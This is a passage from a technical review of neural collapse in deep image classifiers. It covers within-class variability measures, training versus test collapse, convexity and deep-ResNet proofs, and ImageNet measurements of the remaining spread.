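### Measures closer to classification error

The collapse ratio can also be dominated by a few directions in which the class means barely differ. On a real dataset the class means do not form an exact simplex, and they differ much more in some directions than in others. In Xu and Liu's ImageNet network, the 999th eigenvalue of Σ_B was about 0.002, so the pseudoinverse multiplies any scatter in that direction by about 500. Software usually sets the smallest eigenvalues to zero before inverting, but researchers have to choose the cut-off, and the reported ratio can depend on it.

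Xu and Liu propose to use the total covariance instead, in what they call the variability collapse index:

VCI = 1 − Tr(Σ_T† Σ_B) / rank(Σ_B)

The rank is the number of dimensions that the centred class means span. The index lies between 0 and 1. When the rank is C − 1, the index equals the squared error of the best linear classifier divided by that of a classifier that gives every image the same scores. For the two example classes, the index is 0.33 at first, 0 with diag(1, 0) and 0.5 with diag(0, 1). An invertible linear transformation of the features, which a linear classifier could undo, never changes the index but can change the collapse ratio. In one of Xu and Liu's examples, such a transformation doubles the ratio from 1 to 2 by mixing harmless scatter into the direction that separates the classes.

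For a single pair of classes, the scatter that matters most lies along the line between their means. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, use a directional version of the class-distance normalised variance. It takes the variance σ² of class i along this line and divides it by the squared distance d² between the two means. An image of class i is closer to the wrong mean only if its features stray more than d/2 towards it. Cantelli's inequality, a general bound on how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, gives

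P(error) ≤ σ² / (σ² + d²/4) ≤ 4σ²/d²

In the first version of the example, σ² is 0.5 and d is 2, so at most a third of the images of one class can be closer to the other class's mean. With diag(1, 0), σ² is zero and no such errors occur, although the total spread is the same. Luthra and colleagues prove that no bound based on the variance alone can improve on the factor of 4. They also found that in networks that learn from images without labels, the directional variance fell sharply during training even where the ordinary variance remained large. Classes can therefore be well separated without each one shrinking to a point.

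The measures can move in opposite directions. In another experiment, Xu and Liu trained ImageNet networks with a penalty meant to control how closely the features of each class point in the same direction. Between the weakest and strongest nonzero penalties, the average cosine distance within classes (one minus the cosine of the angle between two images' features) fell from 0.41 to 0.17 and the VCI fell from 0.72 to 0.67, but the trace ratio rose from 2.8 to 10.0. Accuracy stayed within half a percentage point throughout. The classes became much tighter by angle but much looser relative to the distances between their means. This may be because the penalty drew all classes towards a shared direction, which would reduce both the distances between class means and the angles within each class.

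### Training images and new images

In training collapse, the features of every training image converge to the point of its class. Hui and colleagues define two versions for new images. Weak test collapse allows a new image's features to converge to any of the C class points, whereas strong test collapse, which is impossible in practice, requires them to converge to the point of the image's most probable class. All three definitions let the number of training steps grow without limit while the training set stays fixed, and both test versions must hold for training sets of any size.

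Weak test collapse is at least possible. Hui and colleagues describe how to produce it by training a network as usual, then adding layers that replace its features with a vector that has a 1 for the predicted class and zeros for all others. Every new image then maps to one of C points, and the accuracy does not change. Ordinary networks are unlikely to do this without such added layers, because they would have to map a continuous range of images to isolated points.

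Hui and colleagues tested for strong collapse by computing the trace ratio on test images, using the class means of those images. They tested for weak collapse by running k-means, which finds C centres close to the data, and measuring the distance from each image to the nearest centre. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the spread on training images approached zero, but the spread on test images did not by either criterion. The test spread was smaller by the weak criterion than by the strong one. They then measured strong collapse for fifteen combinations of dataset and architecture, and the spread on test images did not become negligible in any of them.

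When Hui and colleagues varied the size of the training set, the two kinds of spread moved in opposite directions, both for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and for a VGG network on subsets of FashionMNIST. All runs stopped when the training loss reached one millionth, so the networks trained on more images fitted them about as well but still had more training spread. Hui and colleagues expect this spread to reach zero for every set size if training continues forever. That would mean the networks with larger sets were only slower to collapse, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would ever collapse completely.

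It also leaves open whether the total number of images or the number per class matters, since the number of classes was the same throughout. This matters for ImageNet, which has 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10 but only about as many per class as the smallest CIFAR-10 subset in the experiment.

Galanti and colleagues approach the question from the other side and ask how much of the collapse on training images must carry over to new ones. For two classes, let V_train be the class-distance normalised variance on the training images and V_new its value over all possible images. They prove that, with high probability,

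V_new ≤ (V_train + B)(1 + A)²

The term A depends on how far the class means of the training images are from the true class means, relative to the distance between classes. B depends on similar errors in the estimated variances. Both typically shrink in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of training images per class, so quadrupling m roughly halves both. If the training spread is zero, the spread on new images is at most B(1 + A)².

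Hui and colleagues do not count this as test collapse, because the bound tends to zero only as the dataset grows. The two results are compatible, since the spread on new images can level off above zero for a fixed dataset. The bound also falls as the dataset grows, which is consistent with the test half of the experiment on training set size. However, the bound may be loose for real networks. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck Through Neural Collapse Emergence*, prove a similar result in which the network's complexity is measured using the product of the sizes of its weight matrices, which can be very large in a deep network.

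Sakamoto and Sato also show why the spread on new images is more useful for predicting errors than the training spread. They bound the test error by an expression that falls as the spread on new images shrinks, provided that the class means lie on the correct side of the classifier's boundaries. The training spread has no such direct connection to test error. However, *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that a particular two-stage training procedure leads to both approximate NC1 and a small test error if the classes are already well separated, which is far from true of ImageNet's overlapping classes.

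Xu and Liu, by contrast, report that test collapse does happen on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by which they mean that the VCI of both test and training images falls during training. But their standard ResNet-50 still had a VCI of 0.72 on ImageNet training images when training ended, whereas full collapse would give 0. This is not collapse on either set of images by the definitions of Hui and colleagues.

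### Falling, small and tending to zero

"Collapse" can mean that the spread falls during training, that it is close to zero when training stops, or that it tends to zero as training continues indefinitely. NC1 is the third claim, which no experiment can observe directly because every training run is finite.

A curve's appearance can also mislead. Suppose that the spread of network A after t steps is 3/log₁₀ t, and that of network B is 0.4 + 600/t:

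| Steps | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.4006 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.4000 |

After a million steps, more than He and colleagues used for ImageNet, network B looks more collapsed, but only network A's spread tends to zero, and it would take a trillion steps to reach 0.25. Such slow convergence is plausible because Soudry and colleagues found that the direction of a linear classifier typically converges at a rate of 1/log t. A spread may therefore still be tending to zero when it seems to have levelled off, or have a limit above zero even if it falls at every measurement.

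Some researchers use a threshold instead of the limit. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* dates collapse to the first epoch in which the trace ratio is below a chosen value. This makes runs easy to compare, but the date depends on the threshold, and a ratio below the threshold does not show that the spread would continue to zero.

The length of training matters more because the spread can take much longer to shrink than the network takes to fit its training images. Sakamoto and Sato show this in a theoretical analysis of gradient descent, where the lag depends on the strength of weight decay. When the lag is long, a measurement taken soon after the network fits the images would find a large spread even if NC1 were true.

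Ordinary training may well stop this early. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked an estimate of the collapse ratio in a ResNet-50 on photographs of birds and of celebrities, and in a language model on two text datasets. None of the four showed strong evidence of collapse after the usual number of training steps. The values for training and held-out images differed by less than a factor of ten, whereas Hui and colleagues found wide gaps after much longer training.

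The limit may also matter little for some of the largest models. Hui and colleagues point out that developers often train on huge datasets for less than one epoch. Such a model never fits its training set, so training collapse does not occur, but it can perform as well as a model that does fit its data.

### Correlations within a collapsed class

The pattern of the remaining scatter can change even when the spread becomes very small. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, studied correlations between units, the components of a layer that each produce one number. They trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 units on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used a squared-error loss, trained for 300 epochs and repeated the training with ten random seeds.

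Each class's pattern comes from the absolute correlation between every pair of units in a layer, computed over that class's training images. Each correlation is the strength of a link between two units. The pattern consists of the 4,095 strongest links that connect all the units without forming a loop, sorted by strength. The distance between two patterns is the average squared difference between their sorted lists.

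To find out how stable the patterns were, they split the images of each class at random into two halves and measured the distance between the halves. They also divided this split-half distance by the average distance between halves of different classes. A result near 1 means that two halves of one class differ about as much as halves of two different classes. The results for the last hidden layer, from the untrained network to the terminal phase, were:

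| Dataset | Collapse ratio | Split-half distance (× 10⁻⁴) | Relative to distance between classes | Dead units per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.25 → 0.004 | 0.7 → 59 | 0.01 → 0.72 | 19% → 26% |
| FashionMNIST | 2.85 → 0.002 | 0.7 → 169 | 0.01 → 0.26 | 21% → 29% |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.3 → 0.034 | 1.0 → 59 | 0.03 → 0.63 | 14% → 24% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.1 → 0.0013 | 4.7 → 68 | 0.11 → 0.28 | 20% → 56% |

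The correlation patterns became far more variable while the features converged. This is consistent with NC1 because a correlation does not depend on the size of the fluctuations. If every image's features moved 99% of the way to their class mean, v_c would shrink by a factor of 10,000 and all the correlations would stay the same. The table shows that the small fluctuations left in the terminal phase follow a less consistent pattern than those in the untrained network. Across seeds and stages of training, a lower collapse ratio went with a higher relative split-half distance, with a rank correlation of about −0.9 on three datasets but only −0.21 on CIFAR-100.

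Dead units complicate this result. A unit is dead for a class if it outputs zero for all of that class's images, so its correlations for that class are undefined. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto set these correlations to zero, which makes two classes with different numbers of dead units appear far apart regardless of the correlations among their other units. Many units were dead for some classes and active for others, from about half the layer on CIFAR-10 to all but one unit on CIFAR-100.

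To correct for this, the researchers repeated the analysis using only units that were dead for fewer than 20% of the classes. The split-half distance still rose to 63 times its initial value on MNIST, 217 times on FashionMNIST and 47 times on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the correction left only 161 of the 4,096 units, too few for a reliable result.

The correction may also miss units that are nearly dead. If a unit responds to only a few images of a class, its correlations depend heavily on which half those images fall into, and that alone could make the two halves differ. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto used only one random split per seed and one kind of network, and they do not claim that collapse causes the change. They suggest repeating the experiment with activation functions that never output exact zeros, which would avoid dead units.

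## Why theory predicts that the spread vanishes

Papyan and colleagues derived the simplex from the shrinking spread but did not explain why the spread shrinks. The usual explanation replaces the network with a much simpler model, in which a short convexity argument shows that the features of each class must coincide. More recent proofs keep the network and its training data but need strong assumptions about depth, weight decay or training time.

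### The unconstrained features model

Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, proposed ignoring everything below the last layer. In their unconstrained features model, training optimizes W, b and one feature vector for each training image. These vectors can take any values, so only the image's label matters. The justification is that a large network can fit almost any function to its training images, so the lower layers could give each image whichever features minimize the loss.

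Mixon and colleagues used squared error and no penalty. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, used cross-entropy and put a cap on the average squared length of the features and of the rows of W. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* replaced the caps with penalties, which are closer to weight decay. For N training images with features h_i and labels y_i, its objective is

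(1/N) Σ_i loss(W h_i + b, y_i) + (λ_W/2) ‖W‖² + (λ_H/2) Σ_i ‖h_i‖² + (λ_b/2) ‖b‖²

The numbers λ_W, λ_H and λ_b set the strength of the penalties on the classifier, the features and the biases.

A model with free features is much more flexible than a real network. For ImageNet and a ResNet-50, the free features are 1,281,167 vectors of length 2,048, or about 2.6 billion numbers, whereas the whole network has only 25.6 million parameters. The network therefore cannot produce every arrangement of features that the model allows. But the prediction requires only the collapsed arrangement, which the network may still be able to produce.

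### Why the spread is zero at the minimum

A function is convex if the average of its values at several points is never below its value at the average of those points. It is strictly convex if the two are equal only when all the points coincide. The proof of NC1 compares any arrangement of features with the one in which every feature vector has moved to its class mean:

1. Hold W and b fixed. The scores W h + b change linearly with h, and the cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, so the loss is convex in h.
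2. All images of class c have the same label and hence the same loss function. Their average loss is therefore at least as high as the loss at the class mean μ_c.
3. The average squared length of their features is ‖μ_c‖² + v_c, where v_c is again the average squared distance from the class mean. Moving the features to μ_c removes v_c.
4. If the class has n_c images, the move lowers the objective by at least (λ_H/2) n_c v_c. The penalties on W and b stay the same.
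5. At a minimum, no move can lower the objective, so v_c must be zero for every class.

The cats and dogs from earlier illustrate the two ways the move helps. The cats have features (5, 1) and (3, 1), and the dogs have features (0, 2) and (0, 0). Suppose the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog" equals the first coordinate minus 2. The correct class then leads by 3 and 1 for the two cats, and by 2 for each dog.

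| | Cats, before | Cats, at their mean | Dogs, before | Dogs, at their mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.181 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Average squared length | 18 | 17 | 2 | 1 |

For the cats, both the loss and the penalty fall. The dogs differ only in a direction that does not affect the scores, so their loss stays the same and only the penalty falls.

The argument works for any convex loss, for classes of unequal size and for any number of feature dimensions. It also works if the features cannot be negative, as in a ResNet, because an average of non-negative vectors is non-negative. *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (2024) proves that if the features are non-negative and the classes are balanced, the class means are perpendicular to one another at the minimum. Subtracting the global mean from perpendicular vectors of equal length gives a simplex, so this result agrees with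 NC2.

When classes differ in size, within-class spread still vanishes in theory, but the class means no longer form a regular simplex. Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, prove NC1 for any class sizes and show that NC2 and NC3 no longer hold exactly. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) reaches the same conclusion about NC1 for non-negative features. If the imbalance is large enough, the small classes merge with one another. Fang and colleagues predicted this from the model and then found it in VGG networks and ResNets trained on unbalanced versions of FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10.

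Training might also stop at a point that is not a minimum. A stationary point is any point where the gradient is zero, including saddles, from which some direction still leads downhill. With W and b fixed, the penalty makes each image's share of the objective strictly convex in its feature vector, so its gradient is zero at exactly one point, which depends only on the label. All features of a class therefore coincide at every stationary point. If the gradient for each feature vector has length at most ε, two features of the same class are at most 2ε/λ_H apart. With a weaker penalty, the gradients must be smaller for this bound to guarantee a small spread.

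One stationary point is useless because all features and weights are zero there. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* shows that if the classes are balanced and there are more feature dimensions than classes, every stationary point that is not a global minimum is a saddle with a downhill direction, and gradient descent from a random start almost surely escapes it. The condition on dimensions matters for this result and for the simplex, but not for NC1. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, too few for a simplex of 1,000 classes, but its spread should still be zero according to the model.

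### What goes wrong without the penalty

Without the penalty on features, moving the two dogs' features to their mean would not change the objective, so the collapsed and spread-out arrangements would be equally good. Xu and Liu's construction, described earlier, relies on the same fact.

Gradient descent doesn't remove such scatter either. The gradient of the loss with respect to a feature vector is Wᵀ times the errors in the network's output, so it has no component in any direction v with Wv = 0. Any collapse without a penalty must therefore have another cause.

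Mixon and colleagues ran gradient descent on three classes with three images each and 15 feature dimensions. The closer to zero the features and weights started, the closer the result was to full collapse. Their analysis of the early steps explains this. The part of the features that lines up with the classifier grows exponentially, while the differences between images of one class stay the same size. The class means therefore outgrow the spread, and more spread remains when the starting values are larger. Mixon and colleagues also prove convergence to full collapse from certain starting points, but the features of each class already coincide at these points, so the theorem explains why the simplex forms, not why the spread vanishes.

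Under cross-entropy, features and weights can grow without limit, so the spread could vanish relative to the class means even if its absolute size never changed. Earlier work, reviewed in *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025), proved that the direction of the weights and features converges to a stationary point of a largest-margin problem. The best solutions to that problem are collapsed, but the stationary point could be a saddle without collapse. Garrod and colleagues prove that training does reach the collapsed geometry from a special family of starting points, in which the features of each class again already coincide, if the number of classes is a power of two. They also find that progress slows exponentially as the scores grow, and that training can stay near a saddle for an arbitrarily long time.

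A feature penalty makes scatter that doesn't affect the scores decay, but the decay can be very slow. One experiment in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* used a feature penalty of 0.00001. With that penalty, plain gradient descent on the unconstrained model with a step size of 0.05 would shrink this scatter by one part in two million per step. Halving it would take about 1.4 million steps, more than twice the length of He and colleagues' ImageNet run. This figure doesn't predict the decay time in a real network, where shared weights move all the features together, but it shows that a proof about the minimum may be of little use for predicting the result of a run of ordinary length.

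### From penalised features to weight decay

Weight decay penalises a network's weights rather than the lengths of its features. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* argues that the two are related because, when the inputs are bounded, the sizes of the weights limit how long the features can be. Penalising the weights therefore also discourages long features. But the convexity proof also requires the penalty to shrink when features move to their class mean. That might not happen in a real network, where mapping two very different photographs to exactly the same point might take larger weights than keeping them slightly apart.

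Fang and colleagues acknowledge this gap, writing that their derivation "lacks rigor". They assume that the features a network can produce when the size of its weights is limited fill roughly the same region as all features with a limited average squared length. To partly support this assumption, they prove that the simplex geometry of full collapse does not emerge if the limit uses a different measure of length. This shows that the geometry depends on the assumption, but not that the assumption holds for real networks.

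Experiments on small datasets also support the theory. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* compares ResNet-18s trained with ordinary weight decay to ResNet-18s trained with penalties on only the last-layer features and the classifier. The features collapsed to a similar degree, and test accuracy was nearly the same, at 99.60% against 99.57% on MNIST and 78.42% against 77.92% on CIFAR-10. The features also collapsed with three quite different optimisers.

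In another experiment, the researchers gave every CIFAR-10 image a random label, so that images with the same label had nothing else in common. Wider networks came closer to zero training error and also collapsed more. This is good evidence that a large enough network can set the features of 50,000 small images almost as freely as the model assumes. It also suggests that collapse depends on the network's size relative to the task, which makes it risky to extrapolate from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet.

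### A small network with real inputs

*Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* proves NC1 for a network that computes its features from its inputs. The feature vector of an image x is an average over infinitely many neurons,

h(x) = average of a σ(uᵀx)

where u holds a neuron's incoming weights, a is the vector of its p outgoing weights, and σ is a smooth, bounded function such as tanh. The scores are γWh(x), with a fixed number γ. Theorists refer to this as the mean-field regime, because they describe the neurons by their overall distribution instead of one at a time. Training minimises squared error with weight decay, and a little random noise keeps the distribution spread out.

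The central theorem concerns points where the gradient with respect to the neurons is small. The proof has two main steps:

1. At a stationary point, weight decay pulls each vector a towards zero and the loss pulls it the other way. The pull of the loss is always a combination of the rows of W. Once the noise averages out, the features must therefore also be combinations of the rows of W, so nothing remains in directions that do not affect the scores.
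2. A small loss means that γWh is close to the target y, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. This fixes the remaining part of h, because only one combination of the rows of W produces exactly these scores.

Together they give

h = (1/γ) W†y + error

where W† is the pseudoinverse of W. The first term depends only on the label and is the same for all images of a class, so any spread must come from the error. Its squared size, summed over all n images, is at most a sum of two kinds of terms. One is 2n × loss / (γ²s²), where s is the smallest singular value of W, the least that W stretches any combination of its rows. The others grow with the squared gradient norm ε², the largest of them in proportion to nε²/λ⁴, where λ is the strength of weight decay on the neurons.

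The bound therefore limits the remaining spread in terms of two measurable quantities, the loss and the gradient. But it also depends on 1/λ⁴, which is 10¹⁶ at a typical weight decay of 0.0001. Even if the other constants were about 1, the gradient norm would have to be well below 10⁻⁸ before the bound guaranteed a small spread. The true spread could be much smaller than the bound, but the theorem does not show that it is.

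The paper then proves that training reaches such points under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For any chosen level of spread, if weight decay is weak enough and training continues long enough, the spread falls below this level and stays there, except for periods of limited total length. The theorem gives no formula for how long this takes. It also requires far weaker weight decay than is used in practice. Even if all other constants are 1, the strength must be below (2n)⁻⁶, which is less than 10⁻³⁸ for ImageNet's training set. The theorem therefore cannot cover an actual ImageNet run, although collapse probably does not require this condition.

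Two small experiments agree with the theory. One used MNIST digits regrouped into three classes, and the other used three broad groups of CIFAR-100 images, converted to feature vectors by a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. In both, the spread fell along with the loss and the gradient norm. The networks had the theory's three-layer structure, with no nonlinear function between the features and the neurons' outgoing weights. The paper leaves networks with a nonlinear function there, such as ResNets, to future work.

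### Deep residual networks and transformers

Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, come closer to the networks that people train on ImageNet. They study networks built from many blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input:

next features = LN(h + σ(Vh + c))

V and c are the weights and biases of the block, and σ sets negative values to zero. LN (layer normalisation) subtracts the average of a vector's entries and rescales the vector, so that every feature vector has the same length. This fixed length removes the need for a separate penalty on features, because any length in directions that do not affect the scores leaves less for the directions that separate the classes.

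Their main theorem assumes:

- one linear layer in each block, or in the corresponding part of each transformer block
- weight decay of constant strength, except on biases and on the first layer
- balanced classes, and no two identical training images
- cross-entropy or squared-error loss
- parameters at the global minimum of the training objective

Under these conditions, the last-layer features and the classifier approach full collapse as the number of blocks L grows.

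The proof shows that a deep residual network can rearrange its features with almost no weight penalty. Suppose a network has to multiply a number by eᵃ. A single block needs a fairly large weight to do this. With L blocks, each can multiply the number by 1 + a/L, which gives nearly eᵃ in total. The sum of the squared weights is then L × (a/L)² = a²/L, which tends to zero as L grows. In the full construction, a separate group of blocks moves each training image along a smooth path to its place in the collapsed arrangement while leaving the other images where they are. The total penalty for all these moves also tends to zero, in proportion to 1/L up to logarithmic factors. In the limit, only the penalty on the classifier remains, and the network becomes equivalent to an unconstrained features model with features of fixed length. At least for networks of this kind, the proof replaces an assumption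 that Fang and colleagues had to make.

"Approach" here refers to what happens as depth increases, not as training continues. The theorem compares the best possible parameters of networks with 10 blocks, 100 blocks, 1,000 blocks and so on. At any finite depth, some spread may remain even at the global minimum. The distance from collapse shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√L, so halving it takes about four times as many blocks. The theorem also doesn't show that gradient descent finds the global minimum.

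The proof's construction would need more than a million blocks for ImageNet, because it gives each training image its own group of blocks, while a ResNet-152 has only 50 blocks in total. A real network can move many images at once, so it may need far fewer blocks than the construction, but the proof does not show how many.

The assumption of one linear layer per block also excludes the usual ImageNet models. Standard ResNet blocks contain two or three convolutional layers, and vision transformer blocks have two linear layers after the attention step. For blocks with two linear layers, Súkeník and colleagues prove the same result only if weight decay in all layers except the last shrinks faster than 1/log L as the number of blocks L grows. The multiplication example shows why. If each block's correction is a product of two weights x, the network needs x² = a/L, and the squared weights add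 up to 2a however many blocks there are. Moving the features therefore adds a weight-decay penalty that does not vanish with depth, and with constant weight decay, for some datasets the limit is not collapse.

Súkeník and colleagues tested these predictions with networks of 2 to 34 blocks, trained for 5,000 epochs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of film reviews. The features collapsed more in deeper networks, and for ResNets the trend was close to a power law in the number of blocks. On MNIST, the spread in ResNets with two linear layers per block shrank with depth when weight decay was proportional to 1/L. It barely changed with depth when weight decay was constant, as the theory suggests.

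*A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) describes a related effect of depth in networks without nonlinear functions. If all training samples are interchangeable in terms of their similarities, the ratio of within-class to between-class spread falls by a similar factor with each layer, and the total reduction depends mainly on the number of layers divided by their width. For example, if each layer removed 10% of the ratio, 50 layers would leave about 0.5% of it. Real photographs are not interchangeable in this way, but the result supports the view that collapse increases gradually across layers and is incomplete at any finite depth.

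### The premises and an ImageNet run

These proofs use different combinations of five premises. An ImageNet run normally includes weight decay and has nearly balanced classes, but the other three are not guaranteed:

1. Training error near zero. The convexity argument does not need this, but the mean-field bound requires a small loss. Augmentation and contradictory labels may keep an ordinary ImageNet run from ever reaching one.

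2. Features flexible enough. Every proof assumes that the network can bring all images of a class together at little or no cost in larger weights. No theorem guarantees this for a ResNet-50 or a standard vision transformer on ImageNet. Augmentation makes it harder, since the network then has to map every altered version of a photograph to the same point.

3. Weight decay. Standard recipes include it, but it acts on the weights. The convexity proof needs a penalty on the features, and the proof that connects the two in deep residual networks does not cover ordinary ImageNet models with constant weight decay.

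4. Long enough training. The theorems describe minima, points with a tiny gradient or limits after unlimited time, and none of them gives a usable number of epochs for ImageNet. An ordinary run usually stops early, as Zhu and colleagues point out.

5. Balanced classes. The simplex needs this, but in the unconstrained features model the vanishing of the spread does not. ImageNet comes close anyway, and Papyan and colleagues made the classes exactly equal, so unequal class sizes are an unlikely reason for the spread that they still found.

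## What has been measured on ImageNet

None of the theorems predicts how much spread an ImageNet network keeps, so researchers have measured it, on networks trained in very different ways. In 2020 Papyan and colleagues trained three networks well into the terminal phase. *Classes Are Not Equal* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues) studied ordinary classifiers to find out why some classes are much harder to recognise than others. Zhu and colleagues, three of whom also worked on that study, added a value for the relative spread. *Neural Collapse by Design* (Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) changed the training loss to produce collapse.

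| Source | Networks and recipe | Training accuracy | Images measured | Result on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papyan and colleagues | VGG-19, ResNet-152, DenseNet-201; 600 photographs per class, 300 epochs, no augmentation | at least 99.6% | training | collapse ratio fell but stayed above 1 |
| Cui and colleagues | ResNet-50; full training set, 300 epochs | not reported | not specified | classifier rows nearly equal in length; more feature variance in hard classes |
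| Zhu and colleagues | ResNet-50 | not reported | not specified | relative spread of 0.3285 |
| Koromilas and colleagues | ResNet-50; full training set, 500 epochs, random crops and mirror images, modified losses | not reported | none | accuracy of 76.4% to 76.7%, but no measure of collapse |

Xu and Liu's standard ResNet-50, described earlier, adds a variability collapse index of 0.72 on the training images, where full collapse would give 0.

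### The 2020 runs

For ImageNet, Papyan and colleagues chose larger networks than for most of the other datasets. They removed dropout, which sets random features to zero during training and would therefore scatter the features. Each run lasted 300 epochs with batches of 256 images, or about 703,000 steps. They cut the step size tenfold at epoch 150 and again at epoch 225. They tried ten initial step sizes for each network and, as on the other datasets, published only the curves of the most accurate model.

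All three networks reached the terminal phase, which starts at 99.6% training accuracy. At that threshold, a network can still misclassify 2,400 of the 600,000 training images, or between two and three per class.

The collapse ratio fell during training. Papyan and colleagues plot it on a logarithmic scale and write that the variation "becomes negligible as training proceeds". From the first row of those plots, which covers one of the three networks, Zhu and colleagues read a final ratio of around 0.0001 for MNIST but above 1 for ImageNet. If that reading is right, the variation became negligible on the small datasets but not on ImageNet.

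Some details of the training setup worked against collapse on ImageNet. The weight decay was 0.0001, a fifth of the 0.0005 used for the other datasets, and in most of the theory a penalty of this kind removes the spread. The choice of models also favoured accuracy, so one of the unpublished runs may have collapsed further. After epoch 225 the step size was 1% of its initial value, so a curve that flattens there may do so because the steps are small rather than because the spread is approaching a limit above zero.

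The smaller training set, by contrast, probably reduced the spread. It had 600 images per class, about half of what ImageNet offers, and Hui and colleagues found less within-class spread on the training data when they used fewer CIFAR-10 images. A network trained for as long on all of ImageNet might therefore keep even more spread.

During the terminal phase, test accuracy rose for VGG but fell for ResNet and DenseNet. Papyan and colleagues selected the models for high accuracy in the last epoch, so a poor choice of step size is unlikely to explain the two declines.

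### What a collapse ratio above 1 means

A ratio above 1 sounds as if the classes overlap, which would be odd in networks that label 99.6% of their training images correctly. With 1,000 classes, however, there need not be any overlap. Suppose that the class means form an exact simplex and that the scatter is equally large in every direction within their span. If r is the collapse ratio, the distance from a class mean to the midpoint between it and another class mean is

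√((C − 1)/(2r)) standard deviations

Let m be the length of a centred class mean. The trace of Σ_B is m², split equally among C − 1 directions, so the between-class variance in each direction is m²/(C − 1). The squared distance between two class means stays close to 2m² as the number of classes grows. With many classes, within-class scatter can therefore equal the between-class variance in every direction and still be small compared with the distance between any two means.

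| Classes | Collapse ratio | Distance to the midpoint, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 212 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 7.1 |

If the collapse ratio were 1 and the scatter Gaussian, then with ten classes about one image in 60 would lie closer to the mean of any particular wrong class than to the mean of its own, and with 1,000 classes practically none would. The collapse ratios of MNIST and ImageNet differ by a factor of about 10,000, but the distances in the table differ by a factor of only about ten.

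Even so, a class with a ratio of 1 is far from a single point. Within the span alone, its images would typically lie as far from their class mean as that mean lies from the global mean. This scatter is spread over 999 directions, so little of it points towards any one other class. In a real network, more of it may point towards similar classes, such as other breeds of dog, and those classes would then be closer to overlapping than the table suggests.

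### The relative spread of ordinary networks

Zhu and colleagues report a relative within-class spread of 0.3285 on ImageNet and 0.00075 on MNIST. At the ImageNet value, scatter around the class mean accounts for about 10% of the features' average squared length. If an image's features deviate from the class mean by this amount and at right angles to it, they point about 18 degrees away from it, compared with 0.04 degrees on MNIST.

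It is not entirely clear how the ImageNet value was obtained. Zhu and colleagues credit it to Cui and colleagues, but the plot they cite shows a different quantity, the "variance norm" of each class. Cui and colleagues define this as "the ℓ2-norm of the class mean feature variance". Read literally, this is the length of the vector whose entries are the variances of the 2,048 features over the images of a class. Zhu and colleagues also use the term "variance norm", but their formula is the square root of the average squared distance from the class mean, which is √v_c in the notation used here.

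The two definitions give different numbers. Take a class in which each of the 2,048 features has a variance of 0.1:

| | Length of the vector of variances | √v_c |
|---|---|---|
| Original features | 4.5 | 14.3 |
| All features doubled | 18.1 | 28.6 |

Doubling the features also doubles the length of the class mean, so the relative spread stays the same if it is computed from √v_c but doubles if it is computed from the vector of variances. The value of 0.3285 can be compared with values from other networks only if Zhu and colleagues used √v_c, as their notation indicates.

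Another ImageNet measurement suggests a considerably larger spread. In one of Xu and Liu's ResNet-50s, trained with a weak penalty on the angles within classes, the average cosine distance between two images of the same class was 0.41. If the features have similar lengths, the average cosine within a class is about 1/(1 + s²), where s is the spread relative to the length of the class mean. A distance of 0.41 then corresponds to a relative spread of about 0.83, while a spread of 0.3285 would give a distance of about 0.10. The networks may differ because of their training recipes or the images measured, but either way 0.3285 is the value for one network and is not a constant of ImageNet.

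Neither Cui and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues report training accuracy, so there is no evidence that their networks reached the terminal phase. Cui and colleagues trained their ResNet-50 for about 1.5 million steps, twice as many as in the 2020 runs, and it reached 77.8% accuracy on the validation images. Although this training was long, Zhu and colleagues name early stopping and data augmentation among the reasons modern networks do not collapse fully. The value of 0.3285 therefore describes an ordinary ImageNet classifier and is not a test of the 2020 conjecture, which concerns the terminal phase.

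The comparison with MNIST has similar limits. Zhu and colleagues used the same training configuration for both datasets, though with a smaller ResNet-18 for MNIST. In one of the ten MNIST classes, the spread was 0.0032 and the class mean had a length of 6.75, which shows that the training configuration alone does not prevent collapse. This comparison is better controlled than the one in the 2020 paper, where weight decay differed between datasets. But a network can fit MNIST almost perfectly with nearly any training configuration. The contrast with ImageNet could come from the difficulty of the images, the number of classes, or the fact that the ImageNet network never fitted its training set.

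### Lengths and angles of the classifier weights

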